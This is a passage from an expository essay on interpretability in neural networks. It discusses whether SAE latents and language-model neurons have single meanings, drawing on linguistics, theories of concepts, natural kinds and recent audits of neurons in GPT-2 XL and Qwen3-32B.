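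Other units carry one variable each but can be understood only together. In a one-layer model, a latent changes the score of each possible next word in proportion to its activation. A latent that tracks temperature can therefore make "pleasant" steadily more likely or steadily less likely relative to "unpleasant" as it gets warmer, but it can't switch from one to the other. If people describe 20 degrees as pleasant and both 0 and 40 as unpleasant, the model needs at least two latents. One could raise the score of "pleasant" relative to "unpleasant" with every degree, while another could activate only above 20 degrees and lower it twice as fast. Someone who studied only the first would conclude that the model associates heat with pleasant weather. Both latents satisfy the definition of monosemanticity by a single causal variable, but neither alone shows how the model uses temperature.

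## Whether human concepts meet the standard

Researchers often judge whether a unit has one meaning by looking for a short label, but the words in the label may have several meanings themselves. *MetaSAEs* describes a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that fires on "cookies" in recipes and also in text about web browsers, where a cookie is a small file that helps a site track its visitors. "Cookies" would be an accurate one-word label for this latent, and it would hide the fact that the latent mixes two things. (The paper's training penalty separated them, giving one latent for the food and two for the web sense.)

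### Counting the meanings of a word

Linguists distinguish homonymy from polysemy. A homonym has unrelated meanings, such as "bank" for the side of a river and for a place that keeps money. A polysemous word has related meanings. "Book" can refer to a physical object or to the text printed in it, and burning a book usually destroys only the object. A word can also have one general meaning that leaves out a detail. "Uncle" doesn't specify whether the man is the mother's brother or the father's, but few people would say it has two meanings.

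The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes several tests for telling these cases apart:

| Test | Sign of several meanings | Sign of one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Use the word once for both cases | "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke | "Toronto and numbers exist" sounds normal |
| Affirm and deny the word | "That bank isn't a bank" can be true | "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction |
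| Look for a single definition | "Bank" has only a list of alternatives | An uncle is a parent's brother |
| Look at other languages | We would expect separate words for the two kinds of bank | We would be surprised to find separate words |

The tests work well on clear cases such as "bank" but can disagree about others. "Uncle" has a single definition, yet Croatian has one word for a father's brother and another for a mother's. Even a single test can give two answers for the same word. It sounds odd to call a dissertation "thought provoking and yellowed with age", but much less odd to call it "still thought provoking although yellowed with age". Geeraerts (1993), in *Vagueness's puzzles, polysemy's vagaries*, divides the tests into logical, linguistic and definitional ones and argues that they can contradict each other, so a word can have separate meanings by one kind of test and a single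 vague meaning by another. *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication* argues that the tests may nevertheless survive polysemy, depending on how we explain sentences like the one about the dissertation, but that they may be much harder to carry out than people thought.

Dictionaries don't settle how many senses a word has, because different dictionaries often divide the same word differently. Kilgarriff concludes in *What is word sense disambiguation good for?* that a set of senses exists only relative to a human purpose. WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, lists more than 40 senses for the verb "run", including separate entries for "move fast" and "travel rapidly". Whether a unit labelled "run" represents one concept therefore depends on how finely we divide the verb's senses.

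In *WiC*, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) measured how well people reproduce such distinctions. They collected pairs of sentences that share a word, labelled each pair "same" or "different" according to whether a dictionary listed both uses under one sense, and removed pairs that depended on very fine distinctions. Without seeing the dictionary, people matched its labels on 80% of the remaining pairs, but on only 57% of the removed pairs, where guessing would give 50%. *XL-WiC* (2020) reports accuracy of around 80% in other languages too. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados think that people would have done much better with the dictionary's definitions in front of them, so the errors partly reflect not knowing how finely the dictionary divides senses.

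### Testing latents on words with several senses

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used this dataset to test SAEs. The researchers selected 1,112 pairs in which the shared word is a single token for GPT-2 small, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings. One pair contrasts astronauts in outer "space" with the "space" between someone's teeth. They ran both sentences in each pair through the model and found the latent that fired most strongly on the shared word in each sentence. This should be the same latent in both sentences if the word has the same meaning, and a different one if it doesn't.

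The table below shows results for three published SAEs. Its last two rows show what two useless dictionaries would score, one whose strongest latent depends only on the word and one that picks latents at random.

| SAE | Same latent for the same meaning | Different latents for different meanings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 38% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 32% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 30% | 52% |
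| One latent per word | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Random latents | about 0% | about 100% | 50% |

For Gemma-2-2B, the strongest latent stayed the same in 74% of pairs with one meaning and in 70% of pairs with two, so it carried almost no information about which meaning was used. The GPT-2 SAE did better, but its strongest latent still stayed the same in 62% of pairs with two meanings.

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small. In the fourth layer, accuracy rose from 60% with about 6,000 latents to 67% with about 49,000, then fell to 66% when they doubled the dictionary size again. They conclude that there is a best size, but in the sixth layer accuracy was still rising at the largest size they tried.

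They also report that the plain ReLU design beat JumpReLU and TopK, which researchers developed to get better reconstruction at a given sparsity. This ranking uses the F1 score, which is a poor choice here because a dictionary with one latent per word scores 0.67 (50% precision and 100% recall) without separating any senses. In the fourth layer, ReLU scored 0.76, and the better JumpReLU variant scored 0.67, with almost exactly the same precision and recall as that dictionary. The best TopK SAE separated senses fairly well despite scoring only 0.66. Its precision and recall imply that it kept the same latent for 62% of same-meaning pairs and only about 27% of different-meaning pairs.

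A low score doesn't always mean that the latents are polysemantic. They separated senses better from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onwards, so earlier layers may not yet represent which sense applies. The test also uses only the strongest latent. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for the word "space" and another for astronomy, and the first always fires more strongly. Each latent has a single meaning and the pair distinguishes the two senses, but the test counts this as a failure. Conversely, different latents may not correspond to different senses. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the strongest latent promotes "oons" and "istics", which would complete "balloons" and "ballistics". Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent sometimes reflects something other than the word's meaning.

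The score also depends on how finely the dictionary divides word senses. One pair labelled "same" matches the gap between someone's teeth with an open space in the jungle. An SAE with separate latents for gaps and clearings would lose a point for this pair, even though the distinction is reasonable.

### What holds a concept together

Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several accounts of what unites the things a word applies to, even when the word has only one sense. Each account implies a different view of what it is for a unit to have one meaning.

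According to the classical theory, the things a concept covers are united by a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains that the definition must give conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The standard example is "bachelor", which combines "unmarried" and "man". On this theory, a unit means "bachelor" if it fires exactly when both conditions hold, and an analyst could keep dividing it until she reached concepts with no definition. HowNet's basic components of word meaning, with which *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* compares a network's units, fit this theory. But hardly any definitions have survived scrutiny, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005). For example, philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged this definition in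 1963, and dozens of attempts since have not produced an agreed replacement.

Wittgenstein suggested that the things a word covers may have only a family resemblance, with overlapping features but none that they all share. Suppose one game involves competition and skill, another skill and exercise, another exercise and make-believe, and another make-believe and competition. Each game shares a feature with two of the others, but no feature is common to all four. A unit that fired on all four would match the concept "game" perfectly, yet an analyst whose language had no such word might call it polysemantic. Aristotle described a tighter kind of unity in "healthy", which applies primarily to living things, and then to a diet that promotes their health or urine that indicates it. Some neurons may likewise have several meanings that all relate to a central one. But resemblances are easy to find,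 so without a limit on which ones count, almost any mixture would qualify as a single concept.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch began studying family resemblance experimentally in the 1970s. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, say that apples have more in common with other fruit, and are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit. A definition of fruit doesn't explain this, since apples and plums would both satisfy it. According to prototype theory, something is a fruit if it has enough of the properties that fruit tend to have, and apples have more of them than plums do.

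A latent's encoder similarly adds up evidence and applies a threshold. A fruit latent might add one point each for being sweet, being juicy, growing on a tree and being eaten raw, with an activation equal to the score minus 1. An apple scores 4 and activates it at 3, a lemon scores 2 and activates it at 1, and an olive scores 1 and doesn't activate it. This latent would fail a botanist's test because it misses olives, but it might match people's quick judgements well. An analyst who read only its strongest examples would see the prototype but not learn where the category ends.

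Prototypes don't account for everything people do with concepts. If a surgeon makes a dog look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. Nor can the prototype of a combined concept always be worked out from the prototypes of its parts. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, which is typical of neither pets nor fish. If a network has learned to expect this too, a dictionary needs a latent for pet fish, as it does for "the" in physics.

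According to exemplar theories, people don't store a summary of a category. They compare each new case with individual cases they remember. A network that worked like this might have many narrow units for particular fruits, or even particular texts, but no unit for fruit in general. An analyst could find that each of these units had a single meaning and still not find the general concept of fruit.

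The theory theory holds that a concept, like a term in a scientific theory, gets its content from its role in a theory. For example, people know that a virus causes flu's runny nose, and they treat an animal's origins as more important than its looks. The theory theory supports Smith's view that the examples that activate a unit most strongly can't establish what the unit means, because two units could fire on the same animals but lead the network to different conclusions. Like other forms of holism, the theory theory also makes it hard to establish that two people mean the same thing. If they have different beliefs about dogs, it isn't clear that they share the concept "dog".

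Conceptual atomism is the theory of concepts most favourable to monosemanticity. Atomists deny that the concepts behind single words have internal structure, and say that a concept gets its content from its causal connection to things in the world. A dog unit could then have one meaning even if the network recognises dogs by a changing mixture of fur, barking and leads. But if the unit sometimes fires on wolves, we would still have to say which causal connection determines its meaning.

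Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that the debate between prototypes, exemplars and theories gave way to acceptance of all three. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that they have too little in common to count as one kind of thing, so psychologists should drop the term "concept" and study each separately. His critics reply that his criteria for a real kind are too strict, or that concepts meet them anyway. If Machery is right, "Does this unit stand for one concept?" is an incomplete question. A network might have two units labelled "cat", one that tracks how much something looks like a cat and another that tracks whether it is biologically a cat, and neither would be redundant.

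### Too high a standard or a poor test

Monosemanticity may be a stricter standard than human concepts meet. People reason well with words whose senses overlap and with concepts that nobody can define. If networks do the same, an analyst who insists on one sharply defined meaning per unit may split categories that the network uses as wholes.

This is a good argument against requiring a definition for every unit, but it doesn't show that the goal is too strict. The evidence concerns words and people's judgements, not the parts of the brain that produce them. Someone who uses "bank" in two senses may well have a separate internal state for each, and rarely confuses the two. Researchers also want monosemantic units because they make a network easier to inspect. Minds are hard to inspect, so a network that resembled a mind in this respect could still be hard to inspect.

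The more modest conclusion, that human naming is a poor test of a network's units, has better support. The latent for "cookies" gets a simple name despite mixing two things. Zhang and Wang point out that a latent for five unrelated concepts can score as well on automated interpretability as a latent for one, if the explanation lists all five. Conversely, a unit for a family of activities can look like a mixture to someone who has no word for the family.

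Suppose a latent fires on "book" for both the object and the text. Linguistic tests disagree about whether "book" is one concept, but we can avoid relying on them by using the kind of intervention suggested for Smith's noun-number latents. If one variable explains the latent's effects both in a sentence about packing books into boxes and in one about reviewing a book, the latent has a single meaning, even if the dictionary lists several senses of the word.

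A drawback of replacing the naming test in this way is that an analyst may need a series of interventions to understand even a single unit when no human word comes close to its variable.

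## Natural kinds as a model for features

The hope that a network has its own units, which any sound method would find, resembles the old philosophical idea of natural kinds. A natural kind is a grouping that holds regardless of anyone's interests. Zinc is a typical example, whereas "things to pack for a holiday" is a group people make for a purpose. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (1914 translation), Socrates recommends dividing things "where the natural joints are" and not breaking through a part as a bad carver would. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find the same image in the work of Sharkey and colleagues, who write of "carving neural networks at their joints".

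In one of his speeches, Socrates cuts madness into a left and a right side, like a body, and keeps cutting the left side until he reaches a bad kind of love. An animal's leg also has several joints, at the hip, the knee and the ankle. A network could therefore have natural joints at several levels of detail, and the fact that "dog" divides into breeds doesn't show that the network has none.

Williams and colleagues also separate the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries information, from its content, what that state stands for. This is the difference between a unit and a feature, and either could be natural without the other. Zinc is a natural kind in chemistry even if a network's representation of it is spread over hundreds of unrelated units. A network that recommends products might have one well-defined unit for things to pack for a holiday, even though those things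 are not a natural kind.

### Essences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines an essence as a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for belonging to a kind. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam revived the idea in the 1970s by arguing that science discovers essences. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, so a metal with a different atomic number isn't gold, even if it looks like gold. Putnam imagined a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that the liquid isn't water, even if nobody there knows enough chemistry to tell the difference.

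By this standard, a network's feature is a natural kind if all its occurrences share some internal property that nothing else has, such as an activation above a fixed threshold along one direction. If features were natural kinds, there would be one exact set of units, which Leask and colleagues call canonical. Evidence for such a set would be that different sound methods all find it, with no borderline cases. SAEs of different sizes don't find the same set. Putnam's example also suggests that two units could fire on the same texts and still be different kinds, if the network computes them in different ways.

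Requiring natural kinds to have essences may be too strict. The philosopher D. H. Mellor called essences a gratuitous assumption, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* reports arguments that many species and chemical elements lack them. Even a kind with an essence can divide further. All uranium atoms have 92 protons, but those with 143 neutrons sustain a chain reaction much more readily than those with 146, which matters to nuclear engineers even though chemists can usually ignore it. Uranium is still an element despite this division, so a unit that splits in a larger dictionary could still be natural.

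### Clusters held together by a mechanism

Richard Boyd proposed a looser standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses biological species as its main example. Robins tend to share a red breast, a song and a way of nesting. None of these is essential, since an albino robin is still a robin. The properties keep occurring together because robins interbreed and have common ancestors. Boyd called such a group a homeostatic property cluster, a cluster of properties that some mechanism maintains. A mere family resemblance has no such mechanism, and requiring one rules out many arbitrary mixtures.

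A unit for dogs would be natural in Boyd's sense if its typical inputs, the words it promotes and the components that use it went together for a reason. Training could supply such a reason. If predicting "barked", "leash" and "vet" each requires detecting that a text is about a dog, it may take less computation to do this once than three times. Such a unit could miss some dogs and fire on a few wolves and still be natural, because Boyd's view allows kinds to have fuzzy boundaries. To look for the mechanism that holds the properties together, researchers could change one of them, such as how a later component uses the unit, and then resume training. If something maintains the cluster, the old connection should return or the other properties should shift to match.

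But a mechanism can also maintain a mixture. In Bricken and colleagues' example of polysemanticity without superposition, the loss is lower if a neuron fires for two unrelated features than if it fires for one, so training would tend to restore the mixture. Boyd's defenders can reply that a kind must also support predictions. If we learn that a bird is a robin, we can guess its song, but learning that a neuron responds to citations doesn't help us guess that it responds to Korean. Barberousse, Longy and colleagues (2020) class Boyd's view with those that focus on explanatory or predictive power. We then have to decide how much predictive power is enough.

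### Grue and the choice of properties

Nelson Goodman showed that prediction depends on which properties we start with. He called an object "grue" if someone first examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. We expect emeralds first examined after the date to be green, but the same evidence fits the prediction that they will be blue. We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colors, would need a date to define "green".

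The same problem affects labels for units. If the label "dogs" fits a latent on every text researchers have tested, so does the label "dogs in the texts tested so far, and cats in all others". Researchers can never decide between the two labels by testing more examples of the same sort.

David Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others. The most natural, such as mass and charge, account for real similarities between things. The longer the definition of any other property in terms of these, the less natural it is. For a network, the basic terms might be the operations it performs. A feature that one weighted sum and a threshold can pick out would then be more natural than one that takes many steps to compute. A unit that responded to dogs until a certain date and to cats afterward would need some input that tracks the date. Researchers could look for that input in the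 network's weights, although they have no similar way to check an emerald.

But Lewis's answer doesn't settle the earlier choice between describing a computation by $p$ and $q$ or by $p+q$ and $p-q$. Neither pair has a shorter definition unless something in the architecture makes one pair basic.

### Several correct decompositions

John Dupré held that there are many overlapping ways to classify things and that several are equally real, a view he called promiscuous realism. A timber merchant might group western red cedar with cedar of Lebanon because both have fragrant wood that resists rot, while a botanist puts them in different families. Each grouping reflects a real similarity and supports predictions, unlike a group of trees whose names begin with C.

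If one later component of a network uses $p$ and another uses $p+q$, a follower of Dupré could accept a decomposition built on either. Two decompositions that cut across each other would be evidence for this pluralism if each allowed some accurate predictions or precise interventions that the other made difficult.

Williams and colleagues defend pluralism for interpretability and criticise the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", which they think is largely why feature splitting looks like a failure. They point out that biological mechanisms contain other mechanisms. We can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single event, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, such as controlling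 outputs or detecting deception.

This is a good argument against a single correct grain, but it doesn't fully support Dupré's view, because there could be one correct division at the level of cells and another at the level of molecules. Showing that several decompositions are correct at the same grain requires a case like the cedars. The network's structure also still matters when we judge a decomposition by its purpose, since whether an intervention succeeds depends partly on how the network works. The S latent that stays off for "short" is a poor guide to first letters, whatever else one wants from the dictionary. Williams and colleagues allow for this when they distinguish real empirical obstacles from those created by a way of explaining.

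### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". This test requires neither essences nor mechanisms. His examples are frames of 900 black and white dots, in which stripes ten dots wide alternate, with random errors added. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the stripes and list the exceptions. If 1% of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits, and if 25% are wrong it takes about 730. At 50% it takes 900, so describing the stripes saves nothing.

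Many patterns can pass this test on the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts frequent errors, while Brown uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer errors. Both make money. Brown can say that Jones has mistaken part of the pattern for noise, and Jones can reply that his method is quicker and lets him place more bets. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact that makes one of them right.

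This test is weaker than minimum description length when applied to networks, because any saving in description length is enough. The GPT-2 dictionary that Ayonrinde and colleagues measured would count as capturing a real pattern, at least if we ignore its reconstruction errors, and larger and smaller dictionaries might too. A dictionary with one latent per data point would still fail the test.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that the test can't separate real patterns from spurious ones. Any data set is the sum of any pattern we like and whatever is left over. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the height of the sea: a bulge at the equator due to the earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and smaller variations due to tides, currents and wind. How much a pattern shortens the description depends on what else is in the data.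 If the other influences on the sea were different, a pattern with a known cause might save fewer bits than a spurious one. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

His objection fits Ayonrinde and colleagues' finding that the best dictionary changes with how often features occur together. But he assumes that patterns in data are our only evidence of what caused them. For a network, we also have the weights, and we can change an activation and run the network again. These interventions can eliminate some of the candidate features that compression suggests. Suppose we pick an arbitrary direction, such as a mixture of "dog" and a random vector. It has some value on every input, and something in the network causes that value. But if no later component responds to the mixture beyond its separate responses to the two parts, we can explain the network's behaviour without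 it.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind, including people and AI systems, will arrive at roughly the same concepts if they learn about the same environment. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) try to state when this must happen. They use "latent" in the statistical sense of a variable that a model infers rather than observes, so a natural latent need not be an entry in an SAE's dictionary.

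Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two parts of what an agent observes. A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know $\Lambda$, neither part tells us anything more about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out $\Lambda$. In the approximate version, the remaining uncertainty $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ is at most a small number $\epsilon$ for each part.

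Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both types equally likely, and we flip it in two batches of 100. Once we know the type, we can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. We can also infer the type almost with certainty from either batch. The type is therefore an approximate natural latent. The exact number of heads in the first batch satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because we can't work it out from the second batch. If each batch were a single flip, the type would fail redundancy too, since 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about it would remain after one flip.

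Suppose Alice tracks the type of coin and Bob tracks something else. They make the same predictions about the flips, and Bob's variable also satisfies mediation. Any information that the two batches share must then be in Bob's variable. Since both batches reveal the type, his variable must reveal it too, so Alice's concept translates into his. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under these assumptions, only a natural latent guarantees such a translation. Bob could use the whole first batch as his variable, or the whole second batch, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from each.

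This is a precise sense in which an abstraction can be independent of the observer, but it depends on strong conditions. A natural latent may not exist. The agents must agree on their predictions and on how to divide the observations into parts, and the guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows. *Natural Latents* therefore recommends treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500, which makes the result depend again on a choice by the analyst. The proof also doesn't show that real networks learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to do so, because natural latents are compact and don't depend on any single input, but they offer this as an intuition. Some of their evidence that concepts converge comes from research on SAEs, so the hypothesis isn't independent support for SAEs.

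*Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) adds that abstractions almost always "leak", meaning that the details they leave out still have some effect. It suggests that natural abstractions are those that help with many questions. A unit that helped with many questions would depend less on which one an analyst chose.

The theorem's biggest limitation for monosemanticity is that it identifies information without dividing it into units. For example, each half of a long document reveals the language, but language alone doesn't satisfy mediation, because the halves also share a topic and an author. A natural latent over the halves would have to include everything they share. Any two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, so the pair $p$ and $q$ is exactly as natural as the pair $p+q$ and $p-q$. Different observations might separate some of the variables. A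 subject and its verb, for instance, share grammatical number but little else. Researchers would still have to find which unit, if any, carries each variable.

### Joints without names

None of these theories requires a natural kind to have a name. Gold had atomic number 79 before anyone had heard of protons. Dennett notes that if we rewrote his dots as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, the stripes would be nearly impossible to see, although the data would be the same. Creatures with other senses or interests might easily notice patterns that we miss.

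A unit can therefore be natural and still fail the tests that rely on describing it. For example, if Bricken and colleagues hadn't known how base64 works, they might have mistaken their third base64 latent for a mixture.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents could use words to refer to natural latents, but they acknowledge that it would still be hard to work out which words match which latents.

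## The case that neurons or weights supply the natural units

An SAE's latents come from a second network, and the researcher who trains it chooses the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty. Some researchers would rather use the original network's own components as units. In a language model, the obvious candidates are the neurons of the MLP layers. The model's designers have already set the number of neurons, so an analyst doesn't have to choose it.

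Neurons also help with the earlier puzzle of what counts as one variable. We can often describe a computation on two numbers, $p$ and $q$, just as well by $p+q$ and $p-q$. A nonlinear function such as ReLU can distinguish these descriptions because it acts on each neuron separately. If one neuron receives $p = 1$ and another receives $q = -1$, ReLU outputs 1 and 0. If the two neurons instead receive the sum and the difference, ReLU outputs 0 and 2, which convert back to 1 and −1. The architecture therefore favours the neurons' own axes, although an axis can matter to the computation without having a single meaning.

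### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, treated neurons as understandable parts of InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It showed, for example, how the model recognizes a car from its wheels and windows. But one neuron, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated things.

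Cammarata has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that the startup Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence for polysemanticity. He now thinks that 4e:55 detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

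He revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as what they have in common. That leaves at least three possible descriptions, which make different predictions:

| Image | "V shapes" | "Cat faces and car fronts" | "V shapes, especially on cats and cars" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face | On | On | Strongly on |
| Corner of a pool table | On | Off | Weakly on |
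| Round-faced cat | Off | On | Off |
| Snail's shell | Off | Off | Off |

The pool table counts against the middle description. To choose between the other two, we would need to compare how strongly the neuron responds to cats and to other objects with equally sharp outlines. We would also need a more exact definition of the shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron stays off for a dobermann's face, which is almost as pointed as a cat's.

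Cammarata also cites InceptionV1's last layer, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. He attributes the original result to architectural problems that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made those layers look worse than they were.

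If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated features together, the same should have happened with the same number of neurons trained on the same images. This is a good argument against treating superposition as unavoidable at a given size. It also implies that the original last layer was harder to read than it needed to be, so how easy a network is to read depends partly on how its designers built it.

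### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's general explanation for neurons that look mixed is what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron learns, it starts responding to cases related to those it already covers, and then to cases related to the new ones. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

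Superposition would put features in the same neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one would tell us almost nothing about the others. Recursive generalization predicts that the features in a neuron are related. It also predicts the order in which the neuron learns to respond to them, with "diy" before "do it yourself". Researchers can check this order if they have copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

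Each input in the chain resembles the next, but the first and last have little in common, like games that share only a family resemblance. Whether the neuron has a single causal role depends on what it does in each case. Suppose it makes "kit" and "project" more likely. That helps after "diy" and "do it yourself", but not after "Riy", the start of "Riyadh". If the neuron fires too weakly on "Riy" to matter, it has one useful role. If it fires strongly there, either other parts of the network have to cancel its effect or it must have a second use.

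Cammarata recommends treating a neuron's two or three meanings as a group, because the network probably groups them by similarity. He accepts that bad tools, bad explanations and poor training can all make neurons look polysemantic, and that superposition may also be a cause. But he thinks polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than about the neuron. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he compares neurons to gates and calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question". He would instead ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

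### What the audits counted

Cammarata's figures are for whole neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, but for neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a large open-source model from Alibaba. In the common SwiGLU design, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input. The first passes through a function that brings most negative values close to zero, so it works as a gate. The second can be positive or negative, so the product, which is the neuron's activation, can be too. The neuron scales a fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the model's running state. A positive activation therefore adds the vector, and a negative one subtracts it. The neuron's two poles are its positive and negative activations.

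| Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpretable by the most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% with one main job, 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

The Qwen figures come from preliminary audits and depend on the researchers' thresholds. Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and many of those neurons could still have two jobs, one at each pole. Counting poles is defensible because adding a vector and subtracting it have opposite effects, but it makes the pole, rather than the neuron, the unit with one meaning.

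The two GPT-2 XL figures are not directly comparable. Sampling error explains little of the gap, since a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The model's weights haven't changed either, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or an easier standard. The 2023 OpenAI project used early automated tools and measured whether a neuron was interpretable. The newer audit used modern AI tools and counted neurons with one main meaning, even if they also had minor ones. Researchers could separate the two causes by scoring the new explanations with the 2023 measure.

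A jump from 1.7% to 90% would be even less meaningful, because it would also compare neurons in one model with poles in another. As thezvi points out, the work doesn't show a like-for-like improvement of that size. Cammarata does expect neurons in larger models to be easier to recognise, because each can be narrower. If so, a wider model may divide a concept among more neurons, much as a larger SAE divides it among more latents. The neurons would be the natural units of that model, but another model trained on the same text could have finer ones.

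### What a neuron adds

Other researchers had already begun returning to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they use neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's answers. Sparse circuits shorten an explanation, but they don't show that each part has one meaning.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) addresses that question by looking at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, though an analyst who compared the prompts might well call it polysemantic. An automated description of what activates the neuron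 doesn't include the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is better evidence for single causal roles than a description of inputs would be. But the figure is a share of cases, so a neuron with a rare second role would hardly affect it. The "John" example also shows that the number of roles depends on the choice of concept, because the neuron has one role if we count names and two if we count people.

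Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually keeps getting a fact right until researchers alter many of its neurons. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. A single neuron can therefore be interpretable even though the fact depends on a group of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested neurons as practical tools. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

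### Whether any neuron could count as polysemantic

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata's position implies the reply that an analyst should judge similarity by how the network groups things, not by how people do.

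That reply could be made about any neuron. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin. The list looks arbitrary until we learn that Italy produces all of them. The example shows that a real theme can be easy to miss, but Italy produces so many things that the same label would fit most lists of products. If we can always find a unifying description, finding one is no evidence about the neuron.

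Predictions on unseen inputs would settle whether one description unifies the inputs a neuron responds to or they only form a list. One person writes a description from some of the neuron's inputs and may not change it afterward. A second person, who hasn't seen the neuron's activity, uses the description to predict how the neuron will respond to new inputs. The most useful new inputs are those for which the unifying description and the list give different predictions. For example, if the description is "made in Italy", the neuron should respond to Italian yachts but not German sports cars, whereas a list that includes sports cars but not yachts predicts the reverse.

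Cammarata's most striking example could be tested this way. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on Base64 strings and some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words, and he reports that the Bengali fitted as well. Base64 encodes text in groups of three characters, so the same word looks different depending on where it starts. "print" becomes `cHJpbnQ=`, but "a print" becomes `YSBwcmludA==`. If the neuron responds to "print" in both strings, it seems to have generalized across encodings. If it responds only to the first, it may have learned that `cHJ` is another spelling of "pr". That would still fit recursive generalization, but "words with 'pr' in any encoding" would be the wrong description of the neuron.

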